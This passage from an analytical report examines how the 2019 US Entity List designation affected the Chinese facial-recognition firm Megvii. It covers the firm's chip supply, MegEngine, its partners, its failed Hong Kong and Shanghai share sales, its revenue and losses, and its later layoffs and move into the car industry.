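IPVM also found a patent application that Megvii had filed in June 2019, a month before it published its AI principles. The application described a way to correct wrongly labelled faces in a database, with categories that could include "Han, Uighur, non-Han, non-Uighur and unknown", according to BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*. Healy adds that the system could connect directly to facial recognition the police had already built. A patent application is weaker evidence than a test, since companies often patent things they never make. SenseTime used the same five categories in an application a month later, so the list may have been common industry wording.

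Megvii told the BBC in January 2021 that it would withdraw the application, whose language was "open to misunderstanding". It also said that it "has not developed and will not develop or sell racial- or ethnic-labelling solutions". The claim that it had not developed them is hard to reconcile with the Huawei report. Megvii conceded that it had "lacked appropriate control of our marketing, sales, and operations materials". That might explain a brochure advertising a feature nobody had built, but it less convincingly explains a feature that Huawei recorded as tested.

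Later US statements add less evidence than they seem to. The State Department cited the "Uyghur alarm" in its human rights report, but its source was the December 2020 media coverage, so this is not new evidence. In December 2021, the US Treasury Department separately barred Americans from investing in a group of companies that included Megvii (*Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, 2021). Megvii called that decision "groundless" too, Yicai Global reported in *US Decision to Blacklist Megvii Is 'Groundless,' Won't Affect Operations*.

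## Effects on chips, partners, the share sale and sales

The listing first affected Megvii's hardware supply. Within weeks the company had lost access to American components, including Nvidia chips that were "key to its business", according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for an article in the South China Morning Post. Other effects are harder to isolate because Megvii was already losing a lot of money in 2019, and in the next few years it also faced a pandemic, further US restrictions and a long wait to sell shares in Shanghai.

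### Chips and servers

Megvii needed foreign chips for its own research and for the systems it delivered to customers. The Huawei test, for example, ran Megvii's software on Nvidia's Tesla P4. *Goldman evaluating role in China’s Megvii IPO after US blacklist* (Reuters, in the Oman Observer, 2019) named Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm as suppliers that the listed companies could no longer buy from without US approval. Intel mattered because most servers, including most of those with Nvidia GPUs, used its x86 processors.

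Megvii filed its Hong Kong prospectus in August 2019, when a US ban was still hypothetical. The prospectus had one entry on trade restrictions in 40 pages of risk factors, according to Biometric Update's *Megvii pushes ahead with IPO plans*. In 2021, the Chinese brokerage CITIC Securities recommended Megvii for a share sale in Shanghai in *关于 Megvii Technology Limited（旷视科技有限公司）首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市之上市保荐书*. CITIC wrote that the Entity List designation might restrict the company's purchases of foreign chips and servers for research and customer projects. It expected no major harm to daily sales or to finding new customers, but said the designation might harm frontier research, academic exchange and expansion abroad.

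CITIC was sponsoring the share sale, so it had a reason to play down the damage. But it was also liable to investors for false statements, which usually pushes a sponsor to list every risk it can think of. The vagueness is still odd, because by September 2021 Megvii had spent almost two years under the ban and must have known whether it could get servers.

Megvii showed some signs of stockpiling. Its inventory rose from 208 million yuan at the end of 2018 to 560 million a year later and 681 million at the end of 2020. CITIC attributed the growth to a bigger business, more unfinished projects, and "strategic" purchases that supply conditions in the industry had made necessary. Those purchases may have been a precaution against US restrictions, but many electronics companies bought ahead during the global chip shortage of 2020 and 2021. Inventory is also a poor guide to research hardware, because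 a company would normally record servers in its own data centre as equipment.

CITIC doesn't name a replacement supplier in its risk warning. Megvii did have some technical ability to change chips, because in 2016 it had developed DoReFa-Net, a method that lets neural networks work with less precise numbers and so run on simpler hardware. According to CITIC, products based on it covered ordinary processors, GPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom chips. CITIC classed the method as one for devices such as cameras, so it would have helped Megvii more with changing the chips in cameras than with replacing the GPUs that trained its largest models.

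Megvii still had computing power after the listing. It could keep using hardware it already owned, and CITIC's document describes an internal cloud system, MegCompute, built to manage computing at exascale (at least a billion billion operations per second). This description is the company's own and gives no breakdown by chip.

The listing probably hurt Megvii less relative to its competitors than in absolute terms, because SenseTime, Yitu, Hikvision and Dahua came under the same restrictions on the same day. A customer who wanted a leading Chinese supplier with unrestricted access to Nvidia products had few alternatives. After October 2022, US controls on advanced chips applied to buyers throughout China. The listing therefore made the most difference for those chips in the three years before that, though it still matters for ordinary servers and parts.

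### MegEngine

In March 2020, five months after the listing, Megvii opened its MegEngine software to the public. MegEngine is a deep-learning framework, which developers use to build, train and run neural networks, and it competes with the American PyTorch and TensorFlow. The timing makes the release look like a response to the listing, and news coverage at the time linked it to China's efforts to rely less on US platforms.

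MegEngine is the core of Brain++, an internal system for producing AI models that dates from 2015, so Megvii didn't build it because of the listing. Megvii decided to publish it after the listing, but is not known to have said that the listing prompted the decision. Companies also open their frameworks for ordinary commercial reasons, such as attracting developers and making it easier to hire people who already know the tools.

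The listing also created little practical need for Megvii to have its own framework, MegEngine, because the company could still download American ones. At most, MegEngine offered some protection against a wider ban, and it could not replace the chips.

### Banks and customers

Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and JPMorgan were joint sponsors of the Hong Kong share sale. The day after the announcement, Goldman told Reuters that it was "evaluating in light of the recent developments", while the other two declined to comment. A person familiar with the matter said Goldman had examined the deal thoroughly before signing up. The Entity List designation prompted Goldman's review, but none of the three banks is known to have publicly withdrawn.

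The export rules did not forbid American banks to sell Megvii's shares, so Goldman mostly had to weigh its reputation and whether investors would buy. CITIC later took over as sponsor for the Shanghai application, but that is weak evidence that the American banks had dropped Megvii, because Chinese brokerages handle most Shanghai share sales.

The best-documented customer reaction came from Taiwan. TechNode reported that Megvii won a contract in September 2019 to install a security system at the Taichung Power Plant, and that Taiwan's government began investigating the company after the listing. The listing seems to have prompted the investigation, though Taiwan has its own reasons to worry about a mainland Chinese company's equipment in a power station.

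No large Chinese customer is known to have left. In November 2019, South China Morning Post's *Chinese face recognition firm Megvii denies report it is mulling delay* still named Megvii's phone-maker customers and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, though the newspaper may have copied the list from the prospectus. These companies had little legal reason to leave, since buying Megvii's software did not in itself require a US licence.

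### The Hong Kong share sale

Megvii had planned to raise up to $1 billion in Hong Kong in the last quarter of 2019. After it was added to the Entity List, it still aimed for a hearing before the exchange's listing committee in early November. Companies usually go public five to eight weeks after passing that hearing, according to TechNode, so the shares could have started trading around the end of the year.

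In November, Bloomberg reported that Megvii was discussing with advisers whether to go ahead with its IPO or wait while it tried to get off the Entity List. "The delaying IPO report is untrue," a spokeswoman told the South China Morning Post. A person familiar with the application said that Megvii was still answering the exchange's questions and waiting for its hearing. The IPO could therefore have been behind schedule even if Megvii had not chosen to delay it.

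Hong Kong applications lapse after six months unless the company renews them, so the August filing would expire in late February 2020. Media reported in 2020 that Megvii had ended the process, according to the Chinese technology news site ijiwei (2024).

The Entity List designation was probably the main reason for the share sale's delay in late 2019. It had put one of the three sponsors in doubt, and the discussions Bloomberg described were about waiting for removal from the list. TechNode also pointed to Hong Kong's political protests, which had made some companies hold off, but Alibaba sold shares there that November while the protests continued. By the time the application was due to lapse, the coronavirus outbreak had given investors another reason to stay away.

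Megvii wanted the money from the share sale but did not need it urgently. In June 2019 it had 1.4 billion yuan in cash and bank balances and another 3.3 billion in term deposits of three to twelve months. Its operations had used 674 million yuan in six months, and at that rate the two sums together would have lasted about three and a half years. The cash and bank balances alone would have lasted about a year, which fits Biometric Update's suggestion that Megvii might need new funds "within the next year or so".

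### The Shanghai application

Megvii applied again to list its shares in March 2021, on Shanghai's STAR market, a board for technology companies. BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba-Backed Chinese AI Startup Megvii Files for Shanghai IPO* reported that the company hoped to raise at least 6 billion yuan ($925 million) to add to its capital and fund research in robotics and in cameras and other connected devices. It planned to sell depositary receipts, certificates representing up to 253 million shares in its Cayman Islands parent company.

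The application never led to a share sale. Megvii had cancelled it by December 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market*.

The Entity List designation was probably not the main cause of this second failure. It was public knowledge when Megvii applied, it placed no duty on Chinese regulators, and a Chinese state-backed brokerage was willing to sponsor the sale. Megvii was also an awkward candidate for other reasons. CITIC's risk section covers continuing losses, founders' shares with ten votes each, and a structure in which the Cayman parent controlled some of its Chinese businesses through contracts instead of owning them. Depositary receipts were also still new to the Shanghai market.

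Megvii's rival SenseTime, which Commerce had added to the Entity List on the same day, floated in Hong Kong in December 2021 with a market value of about HK$130 billion, even though the US Treasury had put it under an investment ban earlier that month. Another rival, Yitu, withdrew its application for a share sale. Being on the Entity List did not make a flotation impossible, even in Hong Kong, though it may have made one harder.

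SenseTime is an imperfect comparison because it was larger and sold its shares two years later, when investors had had time to see that a listed AI company could survive. By 2024 its market value had fallen to about HK$55 billion, according to ijiwei. That fall would have made Megvii's shares harder to sell whatever the US government did.

### Revenue and losses

CITIC's document gives a consistent set of accounts from the year before the listing to mid-2021, in millions of yuan:

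| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | First half of 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 854 | 1,260 | 1,391 | 670 |
| Net loss | 2,800 | 6,639 | 3,327 | 1,865 |
| Loss without changes in the value of preferred shares | 532 | 1,262 | 1,405 | 939 |
| Research and development spending | 606 | 1,035 | 999 | 593 |
| Cash used in operations | 747 | 1,591 | 1,033 | 690 |
| Gross margin | 62% | 43% | 33% | 34% |

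These figures shouldn't be combined with those in the Hong Kong prospectus, which put 2018 revenue at 1,427 million yuan. Anyone who set that number beside the 1,260 million for 2019 would conclude that sales fell by 12 percent in the year of the listing. On CITIC's figures for both years they rose by 47 percent. (The lower revenue figure would also make 1 percent of 2018 sales, Megvii's estimate of its Xinjiang business, about 8.5 million yuan.)

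The largest numbers in the table are mostly paper losses. Megvii's investors held preferred shares, which the accounts treated as a liability. When the estimated value of those shares rose, Megvii had to record a loss, although no money left the company. This accounted for about 5.4 billion of the 6.6 billion yuan lost in 2019. Megvii recorded a further 1.9 billion yuan loss on the shares in 2020, so their estimated value was still rising after the Entity List designation. That value was an accounting estimate, not a price anyone had paid, but it would have been unlikely to rise if the designation had ruined the company's prospects.

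The third row of the table is closer to the loss from the business itself. That loss more than doubled in 2019, but the listing was in force for only the last twelve weeks of the year. Research spending rose by 429 million yuan, enough to account for more than half of the increase. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells, also fell from 62 to 43 percent, so Megvii made about the same gross profit as in 2018 on nearly 50 percent more revenue.

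CITIC attributed the falling margin to changes in the product mix, the terms of particular projects, competition, and the amount of material and services that Megvii had to buy. Restrictions on American parts could have raised the cost of these purchases. But the biggest drop came in 2019, and the listing came too late that year to account for much of it.

The listing is more likely to have affected revenue in 2020, when growth fell to 10 percent from 47 percent the year before. Difficulty in getting servers could have delayed projects, and Megvii earned no revenue from projects it could not deliver. The pandemic could also have delayed projects by closing building sites and customers' offices, and the revenue totals do not separate the two causes. The totals also combine Chinese and foreign sales, so growth in China may have hidden lost business abroad, where CITIC thought the listing might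 do some harm.

Megvii's research spending fell by only 3 percent in 2020 and rose in the first half of 2021, so even if the chip restrictions disrupted its research, the company didn't cut back much.

Some of Megvii's financial trouble had no visible connection with the United States. In mid-2021, the buyer in one project, a data park in Liaocheng, China, owed the company 283 million yuan, equal to more than 40 percent of its revenue for the half-year. CITIC warned that Megvii might not collect the money on time.

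### Layoffs and later US measures

The Treasury's investment ban of December 2021 was also in force by the time Megvii was cutting jobs. It covers publicly traded securities, and Megvii had none, so the immediate effect was small, but the ban would have kept American buyers out of any future public offering. Megvii had applied to list in Shanghai nine months before the ban, so the ban cannot be the reason it had given up on listing in Hong Kong.

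Some existing American investors also wanted to leave. By early 2024 the venture capital firm GGV Capital had announced plans to sell its stake. The announcement followed several US measures, including the October 2019 listing, and growing political pressure on American funds that had invested in Chinese AI.

In October 2022, news reports described a new round of layoffs in several of Megvii's departments and linked them to US sanctions and the growing technology conflict. The link is plausible because BIS had introduced the chip controls earlier that month, but Megvii had already cut staff before then, so the controls can't have started the layoffs. Megvii also had reason enough to cut staff after years of losses and with a share sale that had been pending for 19 months. The listing may have contributed by making hardware harder to get and by helping to stop the Hong Kong sale, which would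 have raised up to $1 billion.

The Pentagon put Megvii on its own list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024, too late to have affected any of this. Megvii has since come off that list. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in June, includes SenseTime, Yitu, CloudWalk, Hikvision and Dahua, but not Megvii. Megvii is also not among the companies the notice names as being removed from the previous list, of January 2025, so it must already have been off the list by then. Its removal does not affect its Entity List entry.

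Megvii is still a private company and has moved towards the car industry. In 2024 its self-driving business was hiring steadily in Chongqing, according to a person close to the company quoted by ijiwei. Chongqing produced more cars than any other Chinese city in the first half of that year. In July 2024 Megvii signed an agreement on AI and internet-connected cars with the carmaker Geely and a district government in Chongqing. That November Yin Qi became chairman of Lifan, a Chongqing carmaker in which Geely also had a stake.
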